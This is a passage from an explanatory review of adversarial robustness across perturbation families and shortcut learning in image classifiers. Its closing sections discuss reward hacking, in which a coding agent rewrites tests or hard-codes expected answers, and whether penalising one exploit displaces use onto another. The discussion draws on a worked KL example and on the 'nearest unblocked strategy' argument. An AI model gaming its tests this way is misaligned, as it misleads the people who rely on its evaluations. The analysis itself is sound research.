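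A classifier can resist these movements by ignoring all N positions and adding up the weak features everywhere else, but then an L-infinity attacker can reverse everything it uses. If it relies on the strong feature instead, the attacker can hide that feature among the weak ones. Theorem 2 states that, with an L-infinity limit of 2η, every classifier's average error under the two attacks is at least

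½ − O(1/√N)

The last term shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by √N. As the number of possible positions grows, the lowest achievable average error approaches one half.

The proof shows that when N is large, it is nearly impossible for a classifier to find the strong feature after it has been moved. After a random move, the picture is statistically almost the same as one that contains only weak features, whether the strong feature pointed to +1 or −1. With 49 positions, for example, the noise in their sum has a standard deviation of about 7, while the strong feature contributes only about 1. An attacker can therefore use a two-stage move to make the strong feature look almost as it would for the opposite label. The rest of the argument is the same as for Theorem 1.

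For 49 positions, the bound is noticeably below one half. Tramèr and Boneh estimated it numerically for problems with at least 200 weak features and η = 2/√d, as in the worked example. One classifier had less than 10% error under L-infinity attacks and another had less than 10% under movements, but any single classifier had an average error of at least about 42.5%. They therefore call these families "nearly" mutually exclusive. The mechanism may explain why the L-infinity-trained MNIST network became much worse under three-pixel shifts, though nobody has shown that the network relied on a few features in fixed positions.

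*Can we have it all?* (Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues, 2021) studies random movements, which are more realistic for a deployed classifier than the worst-case movements an attacker would choose. In its version of the problem, the weak features have a pattern of positive and negative signs, so their order matters. A rotation shifts the weak features in a cycle and leaves the strong one in place, like the central pixel of a picture. The paper shows that the most accurate classifier for unrotated inputs can be at least 97% accurate on those inputs but at most 85% accurate after a rotation.

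Their main theorem concerns an L-infinity attacker with a limit of 4/√d, which is 0.04 when d is 10,000. If p is the probability that the strong feature is correct, then every classifier satisfies

accuracy under attack ≤ 1 − [(1 − p)/p] × accuracy on randomly rotated inputs

This limit is severe only if the strong feature predicts the label not much better than chance, meaning p is close to 0.5. With p = 0.55, a classifier that is 97% accurate on rotated inputs can be at most about 21% accurate under the L-infinity attack. With p = 0.95, the same classifier could still be almost 95% accurate under attack, so the theorem rules out very little. When p is high, the rule sign(x₀) does well on both tests. Its accuracy is p on each, because rotation doesn't move the strong feature x₀ and the attack is too small to reverse its sign.

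Kamath and colleagues derive the theorem by applying the earlier result of Tsipras and colleagues to each rotated copy of the data. The same limit holds for accuracy on unrotated inputs, so the theorem cannot distinguish a new weakness to rotation from a general loss of accuracy. In the supplement to *Can we have it all?*, Kamath and colleagues acknowledge a gap between the theorem and the gradual trade-off in their experiments.

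In those experiments, networks trained against larger L-infinity changes gave the same answer before and after rotation or shifting less often. This held on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The measure counts how consistent the answers are, without checking whether they are correct. For one CIFAR-10 network they also report accuracy, with random rotations of up to 180 degrees in either direction:

| Training | Clean images | Random rotations | L-infinity attack, limit 8 |
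|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.89% | 33.99% | 0.05% |
| Adversarial | 80.08% | 33.07% | 44.88% |
| Adversarial, with rotated images | 54.60% | 53.69% | 32.79% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on rotated images by less than a point, about the size of the variation between runs, while accuracy on clean images fell by nearly 13 points. The small drop on rotated images is very weak evidence of a new vulnerability. The tradeoff in resisting both is clearer in the last row, where adding rotations to adversarial training lowered accuracy under attack by 12 points and clean accuracy by 25.

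Building a kind of spatial robustness into a network can similarly make it more vulnerable to small pixel changes. In *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) examined classifiers whose answer stays the same when an image shifts and wraps around at the edges. A linear classifier with this property has to give every pixel the same weight, so it can only use the image's average brightness. If two classes differ in pattern but hardly at all in average brightness, a small change to every pixel is enough to make the classifier mistake one for the other. Singla and colleagues extend the analysis to some simple cases of very wide neural networks.

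### How far the proofs reach

The exact limits matter a great deal in Theorem 1. Tramèr and Boneh show that cutting the L-infinity limit from 2η to 1.5η makes it possible to resist both families, even with the L1 limit raised from 2 to 3. With the numbers of the worked example, their classifier takes the sign of

3·sign(x₀) + 0.02·(x₁ + … + x_d)

Consider an input labelled +1 whose strong feature is correct. The first term is 3, and the second averages 4 with a standard deviation of 2. An L-infinity change of 0.03 lowers the second term by 6, leaving an average total of 1. The L1 attacker can reverse the first term, but because the rule uses only the sign of x₀, this lowers the total by exactly 6 however far x₀ moves. The average total is again about 1, so the classifier is right about 65% of the time against an attacker who picks the worse of the two families for each input. Raising the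 L-infinity limit to 0.04 leaves the problem without even a partial solution, since the second term then falls by 8, the average total becomes −1, and the classifier fails on most inputs.

The proofs depend just as much on the assumed data distribution, and real pixels are not thousands of independent measurements that all carry the same faint signal. Tramèr and Boneh state that distributions like theirs are much simpler than real data and "need not be evidence that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice". They suggest instead that current models learn superficial image statistics that share some properties with these distributions.

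Extending the proof of Theorem 1 to photographs would require an L-infinity attack on a cat and an L1 attack on a dog to produce the same picture, or pictures that no classifier could tell apart. If people can still name the animal correctly in both altered pictures, a classifier that resists both attacks exists in principle, although a network may fail to learn it. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh's L1 training raised accuracy under L-infinity attacks from 0% to 53.4%, so the two families were not mutually exclusive at the perturbation sizes they used.

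Resistance to several families at once has also been proven. *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p≥1* (2019) presents a way to train networks with guarantees for every l_p norm with p≥1. Neither the L1 nor the L-infinity limit it used contained the other, since none of the L1 attacks it found fell within the L-infinity limit, or the reverse. Its results also show that a missing guarantee does not always mean a network is weak. On some datasets, the method could not prove that networks with guarantees only against L-infinity changes were safe from L2 changes, so the upper bound on their L2 error was more than 99%, yet actual L2 attacks succeeded on few images.

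None of these theorems covers fog or reduced contrast, where the benchmark losses were largest. Tramèr and Boneh's problem cannot usefully represent a loss of contrast. The nearest equivalent would be to move every feature halfway towards zero, which changes no signs and so does not change the answer of any rule in the worked example. A proof about fog or contrast would also have to concern typical changes rather than the worst one.

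The closest result is a theorem about colour. *TaFD* (2026) proves, under stated assumptions, that resisting colour changes conflicts with resisting norm-bounded changes. To ignore small colour changes, a classifier's gradient must have no component in the directions that alter colour. If the classifier must also keep its classes a fixed distance apart, it needs a larger gradient in other directions, which makes it more sensitive to norm-bounded attacks. Conversely, the gradient that best resists those attacks generally keeps some sensitivity to colour. A similar argument might apply to lowering contrast, which also moves an image in a particular direction. But the theorem does not prove negative transfer, because it compares a classifier that must resist both families with classifiers specialised for one family each, not with an undefended model.

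## Training on several families at once

Most of the losses described so far followed training against a single perturbation family. Hardening itself may have caused them, or the family may have been too narrow. Training one model against several families at once helps separate these explanations. If hardening itself caused the losses, the model should still do worse than an undefended one on some of the families it was trained against. Tramèr and Boneh found no such loss, although their models were less robust to each family than models trained against that family alone.

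### The "max" and "avg" schemes

Tramèr and Boneh's two training schemes both begin by running a separate attack for each family on every training image. If there are n families and δₖ is the change that the attack for family k finds, training then minimises one of these losses:

max: the largest of L(θ, x + δ₁, y), …, L(θ, x + δₙ, y)

avg: (1/n) · [L(θ, x + δ₁, y) + … + L(θ, x + δₙ, y)]

If the L-infinity attack raises the loss on an image to 0.4 and the L1 attack raises it to 1.6, the max scheme trains only on the L1 version, while the avg scheme trains on both, with an average loss of 1.0. The max scheme prepares a model for an attacker who picks the worst family for each image. Accuracy against that attacker is called union accuracy, because an image counts as correct only if the model withstands every family in the union. Both schemes need one attack per family, so training takes more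 computation as the number of families grows.

Tramèr and Boneh measured how much accuracy joint training loses by comparing these models with models each trained against one family. Even if joint training lost no accuracy, a jointly trained model could at best match the lowest accuracy that any single-family model achieved against its own family.

| Dataset and families | Weakest specialist | Union accuracy, avg | Union accuracy, max |
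|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L-infinity with rotations and shifts | 91.4% | 82.9% | 83.8% |
| MNIST, L-infinity, L1 and L2 | 71.8% | 49.9% | 52.4% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity and L1 | 66.2% | 59.4% | 61.1% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity with rotations and shifts | 71.0% | 65.2% | 65.7% |

Training on several families at once usually added 5 to 10 points of error, and much more for three norms on MNIST. The undefended networks had a union accuracy of 0% in all four cases. On MNIST, the network trained only on L-infinity changes scored 0.2% under the worst rotation and shift, while the one trained with the max scheme scored 85.6%. A network can therefore resist L-infinity changes without failing on rotated and shifted digits.

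Part of the accuracy loss seems to come from how the networks learn. Rotating or shifting a CIFAR-10 image leaves black pixels at its edges. A program could send images with such pixels to the network trained only against rotations and shifts, and all others to the network trained only against L-infinity perturbations. It would average about 77% accuracy over the two families, compared with 73.0% for the better jointly trained network, which had evidently not learned to do this. The CIFAR-10 networks also reached 100% accuracy on their attacked training images, so they failed only on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the networks memorise more because they fail to find features robust to both families.

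### Gradient masking on MNIST

The poor result for three norms on MNIST is partly due to gradient masking. The networks learned to ignore brightness below about 0.3, which blocks L-infinity attacks of that size but leaves PGD without a useful gradient in the other two norms.

The network trained with the max scheme had 75.7% accuracy under L2 PGD, but only 59.7% under the gradient-free Boundary Attack and 56.0% under all the L2 attacks combined. The union accuracy of about 50% includes these stronger attacks.

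Masking can lower the training loss more than real robustness does. Under L2 PGD, the L-infinity specialist scored 78.1%, while the network trained on L2 attacks scored 74.7%. Under the full set of L2 attacks, the L-infinity specialist scored only 11.3%, while the L2-trained network scored 71.8%. A network trained against PGD in several norms can therefore learn thresholds that defeat PGD but leave it open to other attacks. Such a failure is evidence that the training attack was weak, but it is little evidence of whether the three norms conflict.

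### Attacks that combine two families

Union accuracy measures robustness only to attackers who use one family at a time. Tramèr and Boneh also tested attackers who can combine two families, using a fraction β of one family's limit and 1 − β of the other's, for any β between 0 and 1. With β at one half, for example, the attacker can rotate an image by up to 15 degrees instead of 30, shift it by up to 1.5 pixels instead of 3, and then add L-infinity noise up to half the usual limit. The combined perturbation may belong to neither of the families used in training.

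| Network trained with the max scheme | One family at a time | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L-infinity with rotations and shifts | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity with rotations and shifts | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity and L1 | 61.1% | 58.0% |

Against a linear classifier, an attacker gains nothing by combining two norms. If the full L-infinity budget lowers the score by 2 and the full L1 budget lowers it by 4, half of each lowers it by 1 + 2 = 3, less than L1 alone. The small drop on CIFAR-10 suggests that the network behaves almost linearly near the dataset's images.

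Rotations and shifts do not scale in this way. In Tramèr and Boneh's artificial problem, a small shift can move the strong feature away from the position the classifier weights most, which leaves the attacker some budget for changing pixel values. Tramèr and Boneh prove that the combination is stronger than either attack alone, even against linear classifiers of this kind. A model made robust to two families separately can therefore remain vulnerable to mixtures of them.

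### Taking the worst step

Maini, Wong and Kolter, in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, replaced the separate attacks with a single one, multi steepest descent (MSD). At each step, MSD computes one candidate move per norm, pulls each back within that norm's limit, and keeps the candidate with the highest loss. In the four-pixel example, if the limits allowed both moves, MSD would change one pixel by 8 rather than every pixel by 2, because the single-pixel change raises the loss more. Because MSD can switch norms between steps, it can find damaging changes that attacks confined to one norm miss.

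Maini and colleagues limited perturbations to 0.3 (L-infinity), 2 (L2) and 10 (L1) on MNIST, and to 0.03, 0.5 and 12 on CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Accuracy | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, max | 51.0% | 61.9% | 52.6% | 42.1% |
| MNIST, avg | 65.2% | 60.1% | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| MNIST, MSD | 62.7% | 67.9% | 65.0% | 58.4% |
| CIFAR-10, max | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
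| CIFAR-10, avg | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| CIFAR-10, MSD | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

MSD's 16-point gain over the max scheme on MNIST came without any change to the network's architecture or the perturbation families, so the earlier scores were not the limit of what such a network can do. MSD also appears to mask gradients less. Under the Pointwise Attack, a gradient-free L1 attack, the MSD network scored 70.7% and the avg network 45.4%, though their scores under L1 PGD were only four points apart. On MNIST, joint training still produced much lower robustness to L-infinity attacks than training against those attacks alone, which gave a score of 90.3%.

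Comparisons between papers need care, because stronger attacks lower every score. When Maini and colleagues approximated Tramèr and Boneh's evaluation on MNIST, the same MSD network scored 65.2%, seven points more than under their own larger set of attacks with ten random restarts. On CIFAR-10, with Tramèr and Boneh's two norms and smaller limits, MSD beat the max scheme by only two points (63.2% to 61.1%).

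### Fine-tuning from one norm to another

Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, tested whether a little extra training could make a model that resists one family of attacks resist several. Their method, E-AT, trains only on L1 and L-infinity attacks, because a linear classifier that resists two changes also resists every weighted average of them. With limits of 12 for L1 and 8/255 for L-infinity on CIFAR-10, these averages include every L2 change of up to about 0.62, more than the usual L2 limit of 0.5. Neural networks are not linear, but in practice E-AT also made them resistant to L2 attacks.

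E-AT runs one kind of attack per batch, L1 or L∞, and more often picks the kind against which the network is currently weaker. If e₁ and e∞ are the recent error rates under the two attacks, it picks L1 with probability e₁/(e₁ + e∞). An epoch, one pass through the training data, took 160 seconds, compared with 466 for the max scheme and 306 for MSD.

Three epochs were enough on CIFAR-10. Croce and Hein started from large networks, WideResNet-70-16, that other researchers had hardened against L-infinity or L2 attacks.

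| Network | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity specialist | 65.6% | 66.9% | 8.1% |
| The same, fine-tuned on L1 only | 33.9% | 74.7% | 70.2% |
| The same, fine-tuned with E-AT | 54.3% | 78.2% | 58.3% |
| L2 specialist | 43.1% | 81.7% | 34.6% |
| The same, fine-tuned on L-infinity only | 58.5% | 73.5% | 11.4% |

Training against one norm after another erased much of the earlier protection. Fine-tuning the L-infinity specialist on L1 attacks cut its L-infinity accuracy by almost half. In the last row, L-infinity training removed two-thirds of the L2 specialist's resistance to L1 attacks, a family that neither stage of training had included. Both losses are relative to an already hardened network, so they do not show that either network became weaker than an undefended one. Alternating between L1 and L-infinity attacks kept most of the protection, and the E-AT network reached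 a union accuracy of 51.2%.

On ImageNet, a single epoch of E-AT raised the union accuracy of an L-infinity-trained ResNet-50 from 0% to 21.7%, while its clean accuracy fell from 62.9% to 58.0%. The union accuracy of XCiT-S, a vision transformer, rose from 2.7% to 26.7%. The perturbation limits were 4/255 for L-infinity, 2 for L2 and 255 for L1.

### Results since 2024

Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, tried to stop fine-tuning from erasing earlier protection. Their method attacks each image once in L-infinity and once in L1. Where the network still classifies the L-infinity version correctly, an extra loss term pulls its predictions for the L1 version towards its predictions for the L-infinity one. The full loss is

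L = L_max + λ · L_KL

where L_max is the loss on the worse of the two versions, L_KL measures how far apart the two sets of predicted probabilities are, and λ sets the balance. When training from scratch, they also mix in useful parts of the weight updates that ordinary training on clean images would make.

The CIFAR-10 results below use all three norms, with limits of 8/255 (0.03 for Maini and colleagues), 0.5 and 12.

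| Training | Network | Union accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only, Croce and Hein | ResNet-18 | 6.3% |
| MSD, Maini and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 47.0% |
| MSD, repeated by Croce and Hein | ResNet-18 | 43.9% |
| Max, repeated by Croce and Hein | ResNet-18 | 44.0% |
| E-AT from scratch, Croce and Hein | ResNet-18 | 42.4% |
| RAMP from scratch, Jiang and Singh | ResNet-18 | 44.6% |
| E-AT fine-tuning, Croce and Hein | WideResNet-70-16 | 51.2% |
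| RAMP fine-tuning, Jiang and Singh | Best reported | 53.3% |

In Croce and Hein's experiments, the max scheme did as well as MSD, so it probably did poorly in the earlier comparison because it is hard to tune. RAMP beats both by less than a point on the small network. Larger networks and additional training images have raised union accuracy more than new ways of combining attacks have. On ImageNet, Jiang and Singh report union accuracy of up to 29.1%.

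Work from 2025 and 2026 reports further gains, mostly on other datasets or with fewer norms. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) makes mixture-of-experts models, which send each input to some of several subnetworks, more robust. Its union accuracy over the three norms was 18.23% on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.21% for MSD, and 39.65% on ImageNet-100, compared with 35.84% for MSD. In *S2O*, Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026) penalize correlations between a network's weights and report that this strengthens existing kinds of adversarial training.

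*Generalist++* (2025) covers only L-infinity and L2 perturbations on CIFAR-10, with limits of 8/255 and 128/255. Its WideResNet reached 53.29% accuracy under L-infinity attacks and 68.07% under L2 attacks, compared with 46.11% and 53.97% for standard adversarial training. Clean accuracy also rose slightly. The paper's "Union" score of 60.68% is the mean of the model's L-infinity and L2 accuracies. Accuracy against an attacker who can choose the norm is at most the lower of the two, 53.29%.

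The best CIFAR-10 networks withstand perturbations in all three norms on about half of the test images, at larger limits than Tramèr and Boneh used. Some conflict between the norms remains, since E-AT lowered the largest network's L-infinity accuracy by 11 points, though better methods may reduce that loss further.

### Varied augmentation and separate statistics

The most encouraging results on fog and contrast come from training on varied images without an adversary. AutoAugment applies a mixture of image transformations that a search selected for clean accuracy. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast operations, because the benchmark tests those, and trained networks with the remaining transformations. They also trained a separate CIFAR-10 network for each corruption, using all the other corruptions for training and the one left out for testing.

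| Accuracy | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, AutoAugment | CIFAR-10, all other corruptions | ImageNet, undefended | ImageNet, AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 96.3% | 96.9% | 95.5% | 76.2% | 77.3% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 94.6% | 90.6% | 57.2% | 65.3% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 95.3% | 90.2% | 44.5% | 56.6% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 70.7% | 93.7% | 58.3% | 68.1% |
| Zoom blur | 80.5% | 89.9% | 94.1% | 36.6% | 34.0% |

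AutoAugment improved accuracy on 14 of the 15 CIFAR-10 corruptions and on 11 of the 12 tested on ImageNet. It raised accuracy on noise as well as on fog and contrast, so a network can improve on both high-frequency and low-frequency corruptions. However, some transformations left in the mixture may still have resembled a change of contrast. Yin and colleagues also found frequencies at which AutoAugment made the network less robust, and they advise researchers to check for new weaknesses whenever they introduce a method.

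Yin and colleagues left out one corruption at a time and trained on all the others. This improved performance on 12 of the 13 left-out corruptions they could test and lowered it by about a point on brightness. The training set often included a close relative of the left-out corruption, such as speckle noise for shot noise. Fog is harder to match with a relative, and performance on it improved by less than a point. Neither experiment used worst-case images, so they don't show that a network can improve on fog while also resisting attacks.

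AdvProp, which Xie and colleagues proposed in 2020, trains on attacked images. In Kireev and colleagues' comparison, it avoided most of the loss on fog but not on contrast. It normalises clean and attacked images in separate layers, which may help because attacked images give a network's internal values a different mean and spread. If a value averages 0 on clean images and 1 on attacked ones, a shared mean of 0.5 is wrong for both. Mixing these statistics may therefore cause part of the harm from adversarial training.

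### Families left out of training

Including more families in training protects against those families, but a deployed model will also be exposed to others. In a small test on MNIST, Maini and colleagues removed the L2 attack from MSD. Accuracy under L2 PGD fell by only 2%, as one would expect, since the L2 norm lies between the other two, L1 and L∞.

Croce and Hein also attacked their CIFAR-10 networks with eight families of perturbation not used in training. The attacker could change a few pixels, a patch or the frame around an image, or choose the most damaging version of a corruption such as fog. The table includes PAT, a network that other researchers trained against changes limited by a measure of how different two images look to people.

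| Accuracy | Undefended | L-infinity-trained | E-AT | PAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 94.4% | 81.9% | 79.1% | 82.6% |
| Few pixels (L0) | 0.1% | 7.3% | 39.5% | 23.3% |
| Patch | 8.1% | 21.6% | 37.7% | 37.9% |
| Frame | 2.6% | 26.2% | 30.5% | 21.7% |
| Snow | 3.9% | 35.9% | 33.4% | 25.6% |
| Gabor noise (striped texture) | 35.0% | 52.5% | 50.2% | 41.8% |
| Elastic deformation | 0.2% | 59.4% | 58.6% | 53.5% |
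| JPEG | 0.0% | 5.1% | 38.7% | 13.7% |
| Fog | 47.3% | 36.0% | 34.8% | 53.5% |
| Worst of the eight | 0.0% | 2.0% | 15.9% | 8.0% |

E-AT beat the undefended network on all of the eight families except fog, often by a wide margin. On fog, all five multi-norm methods that Croce and Hein tested, including max, avg and MSD, scored between 33.5% and 37.2%, at least 10 points below the undefended network. Their clean accuracy was also 12 to 15 points lower, so a general decline could explain most of the loss. But if their fog accuracy had fallen only in proportion to clean accuracy, they would have scored 4 to 7 points higher.

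Adding norms therefore did not fix the weakness to fog, and the network trained only on L2 did better than any of the multi-norm networks, at 44.9%. The average over ordinary corruptions was also nearly the same for the undefended network (71.6%) and E-AT (71.3%). All three norms limit changes to pixel values, and fog strong enough to matter changes many pixels by far more than those limits allow.

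PAT's 53.5% is the best evidence that an adversarially trained network need not lose accuracy on fog, since its clean accuracy was almost 12 points below the undefended network's. PAT used a ResNet-50 instead of a WideResNet-28-10, which may account for some of the gain. Testing on a broader range of families can still miss such losses. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) reports CIFAR-10 results for twelve kinds of attack, including colour changes, snow and kaleidoscope patterns, but not for fog or reduced contrast.

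## Whether the same reasoning applies to reward exploits

Networks trained against three norms at once still lost accuracy in fog, which their training did not include. Training a policy away from one reward exploit may cause a similar problem, because other exploits stay open and the policy may use them more. Older arguments about optimisation and incentives support this idea, as does a simple calculation.

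### The displacement conjecture

For a coding agent rewarded for passing tests, let exploit A be rewriting the tests and exploit B be hard-coding the answers that the tests expect. Let u(B) be the share of attempts in which a policy uses B. If the developers penalise A, the displacement conjecture predicts that

u(B) after training with the penalty on A > u(B) after the same training without it

Both policies start from the same model and get the same tasks and amount of training. The starting model is the wrong baseline, because ordinary reward training may teach B even without a penalty on A.

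A weaker claim is that B remains once A is gone. This corresponds to the "no change" outcome for classifiers and is expected if nobody has acted on B. Use of B could also fall if what the model learned about A carries over to B.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an early argument for displacement in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the reference website Arbital. Suppose designers add a penalty that they believe covers an optimiser's top-ranked option and everything like it. The optimiser's next choice may be the most similar option that the penalty misses. His example is an AI told to make people happy. If its designers forbid it to give people heroin, it will probably find another drug or trick that does nearly the same thing. The designers can block that too, but the problem returns whenever the AI gains new options.

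In *Nearest unblocked strategy*, Yudkowsky gives three conditions for this to happen:

- The AI searches for actions that meet some criterion, so whatever made X attractive can make X′ attractive too.
- The domain is too rich for anyone to list every option close to X. Tic-tac-toe doesn't meet this condition, since anyone can check all nine squares and confirm that no other square works like the centre.
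- The designers cannot define a good result exactly. Chess is a rich domain, but a program can recognise a won game exactly, so nobody has to keep patching its definition of winning.

A coding agent scored by a limited set of tests seems to meet all three.

Yudkowsky offers an argument, not an experiment. As a real-world parallel, he describes people who expect no penalty for obeying the letter of a law while ignoring its spirit. When a law bans a profitable practice, they often switch to something the law only just permits. He admits that people obeying laws are a poor analogy for algorithms.

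The argument does imply displacement for an optimiser that always takes its best option, since it would use X every time before the ban and X′ every time after. Trained policies usually mix several behaviours, so any shift may be smaller. Yudkowsky's proposed remedy is to let an AI choose only from approved kinds of strategy, rather than from any kind that isn't forbidden.

### Rewarding one task at the expense of others

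*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies a related problem in employment contracts, where an employer can measure some of a worker's tasks better than others. Paying teachers by test scores may lead them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Paying factory workers by the piece may increase output at the expense of quality or the condition of the machines. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a human version of a reward exploit, in which a South Carolina teacher gave her students the answers to a state test to improve her own rating.

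How much an employer should pay for a measured task depends on whether it competes with the unmeasured ones. In their simplest case, the employer measures task 1 perfectly and cannot measure task 2 at all. The best pay rate for task 1 is then

pay rate = v₁ − v₂ · c₁₂ / c₂₂

Here v₁ and v₂ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the employer. The term c₂₂ is how quickly task 2 gets harder as the worker does more of it, and c₁₂ is how much effort on task 1 adds to that difficulty. If v₁, v₂ and c₂₂ are all 1, the best rate is 1 when the tasks don't affect each other (c₁₂ = 0), 0.2 when they compete (c₁₂ = 0.8), and 1.5 when work on one makes the other easier (c₁₂ = −0.5). Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that a fixed wage is best when the tasks compete fully for the worker's attention and the job is worthless without the unmeasured task.

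Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a task by paying more for it or by paying less for the tasks that compete with it. Applied to exploits, this suggests that removing the reward for exploit A encourages both exploit B and honest work. If doing one exploit makes the other easier, for example because both depend on finding the test file, penalising A could reduce B as well. Holmstrom and Milgrom did not discuss AI, so this application is an inference from their theory.

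*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) draws the narrower lesson that concentrating on what a reward can measure may worsen unmeasured performance. It is fairly easy to reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but hard to reward it for making room for other drivers.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, turn this lesson into a theorem. In their model, an AI agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities of its work, and the evaluation covers only some of them. They prove that the agent never puts more effort into the unmeasured qualities than its designer would want, and usually puts in less. They also say in their introduction that new forms of gaming tend to follow each fix, but the theorem does not cover a switch from one exploit to another.

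Their model can still produce something close to displacement. Suppose three qualities matter equally, each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, and a measured quality carries twice the weight of an unmeasured one in the agent's choices. The agent then divides its effort like this:

| Evaluation | Quality 1 | Quality 2 | Quality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's ideal | 33% | 33% | 33% |
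| Measures quality 1 only | 67% | 17% | 17% |
| Measures qualities 1 and 2 | 44% | 44% | 11% |

Once the evaluation measures quality 2, that quality is no longer neglected, but quality 3, which is still unmeasured, gets less effort. Even so, total quality rises from 94% to 96% of the ideal.

### A worked example with a KL penalty

Developers often train language models with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the standard objective, which for a single task is to maximise

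average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The trained policy is π and the starting policy is π₀. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π₀, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one behaviour to another cannot improve the total, so r(a) − β·log[π(a)/π₀(a)] must be the same for every behaviour a. This gives

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/β)

Suppose β is 0.1. Honest work earns 0.5 on average because it often fails, while each exploit earns 1. These invented numbers give the following shares:

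| Policy | Honest work | Exploit A | Exploit B | Total exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 95% | 3% | 2% | 5% |
| Trained with both exploits open | 11% | 53% | 35% | 89% |
| Trained with A's reward cut to 0 | 24% | 0% | 76% | 76% |
| Trained with both rewards cut to 0 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Closing A more than doubles the use of B, so this is exploit displacement. Total exploitation still falls from 89% to 76%, so closing A was worthwhile. An evaluation would need to track both exploits to show this, because the fix would look like a complete success if only A were measured and would seem to have backfired if only B were.

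Removing A frees 53% of the attempts, which the remaining behaviours divide in proportion to their existing shares. Honest work therefore also more than doubles, and the policy still uses B about 3.1 times as often as honest work. The increase in B does not show a shift from honest work towards B. A rise in the ratio of B to honest work would be stronger evidence of harm than a rise in B alone, so researchers should report both.

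The effect is small if the policy seldom used A. If honest work earned 0.9 instead of 0.5, the policy trained with both exploits open would use A in about 8% of attempts and B in 5.0%, and closing A would raise its use of B only to 5.4%. With β close to zero, the policy would behave much like Yudkowsky's perfect optimiser. It would split its attempts 60% to 40% between A and B, then use B every time once A was closed.

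Each behaviour is separate in the formula, but a neural network uses the same weights for all of them. Training against A can therefore change how often the network uses B in ways the formula leaves out.

### Shortcuts in image classifiers

Shortcuts in image classifiers are an intermediate case between perturbations and exploits. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere, such as a city street behind a car. Like an exploit, it lets a model score well in training without the intended skill.

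Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, tested whether removing one shortcut makes a classifier rely more on another. They built a dataset, UrbanCars, in which each image has a car in the centre, a background and another object to the car's right. A ResNet-50 has to decide whether the car is an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. In the training images, the background and the object each match the car type 95% of the time, independently of each other, so neither matches in only 0.25% of the images. The test set has no such correlations.

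Some methods reduce a model's reliance on a shortcut by reweighting or resampling the training images, which requires a label for that cue on every image. Li and colleagues gave four such methods labels for the background, the object or both. The table includes two of them: gDRO, which gives more weight to the groups of images with the highest loss, and SUBG, which discards images until the groups are the same size. The accuracies in the table are calculated from the drops that Li and colleagues report.

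| Training | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| gDRO, background labels | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| SUBG, background labels | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| gDRO, object labels | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| SUBG, object labels | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
| gDRO, both labels | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 94.6% | 94.0% | 90.8% |

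With labels for only one cue, all four methods made the other cue more damaging. The accuracy drop it caused grew to between 1.21 and 3.90 times its size under ordinary training, but the drop when both cues misled shrank in every case. This resembles the KL example, where B rises while total exploitation falls.

EIIL, a method that guesses shortcut labels from a partly trained network, had opposite effects depending on how long that network had trained. After one pass through the data, the network relied mostly on the background. Using the labels guessed at this stage cut the accuracy drop caused by misleading backgrounds from 15.3 to 4.2 points but increased the drop caused by misleading objects from 11.2 to 24.7. After two passes, the network relied about equally on both cues. Using the labels from this stage instead raised the background drop to 21.5 points and cut the object drop to 6.8.

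Dealing with both shortcuts together mostly avoided the trade-off. Li and colleagues' method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate final layer on each kind of altered image, including images with swapped backgrounds and swapped objects. It greatly improved accuracy against both shortcuts, but it only covers shortcuts its users know about.

The evidence from ImageNet is weaker. Many training photographs of cartons carry a Chinese watermark, so networks tend to label watermarked images as cartons. Training on altered backgrounds increased the watermark's effect on accuracy for the carton class from 30 to 36 percentage points, but ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the increase amounts to three images. Across all 1,000 classes, the same training slightly reduced the harm from watermarks.

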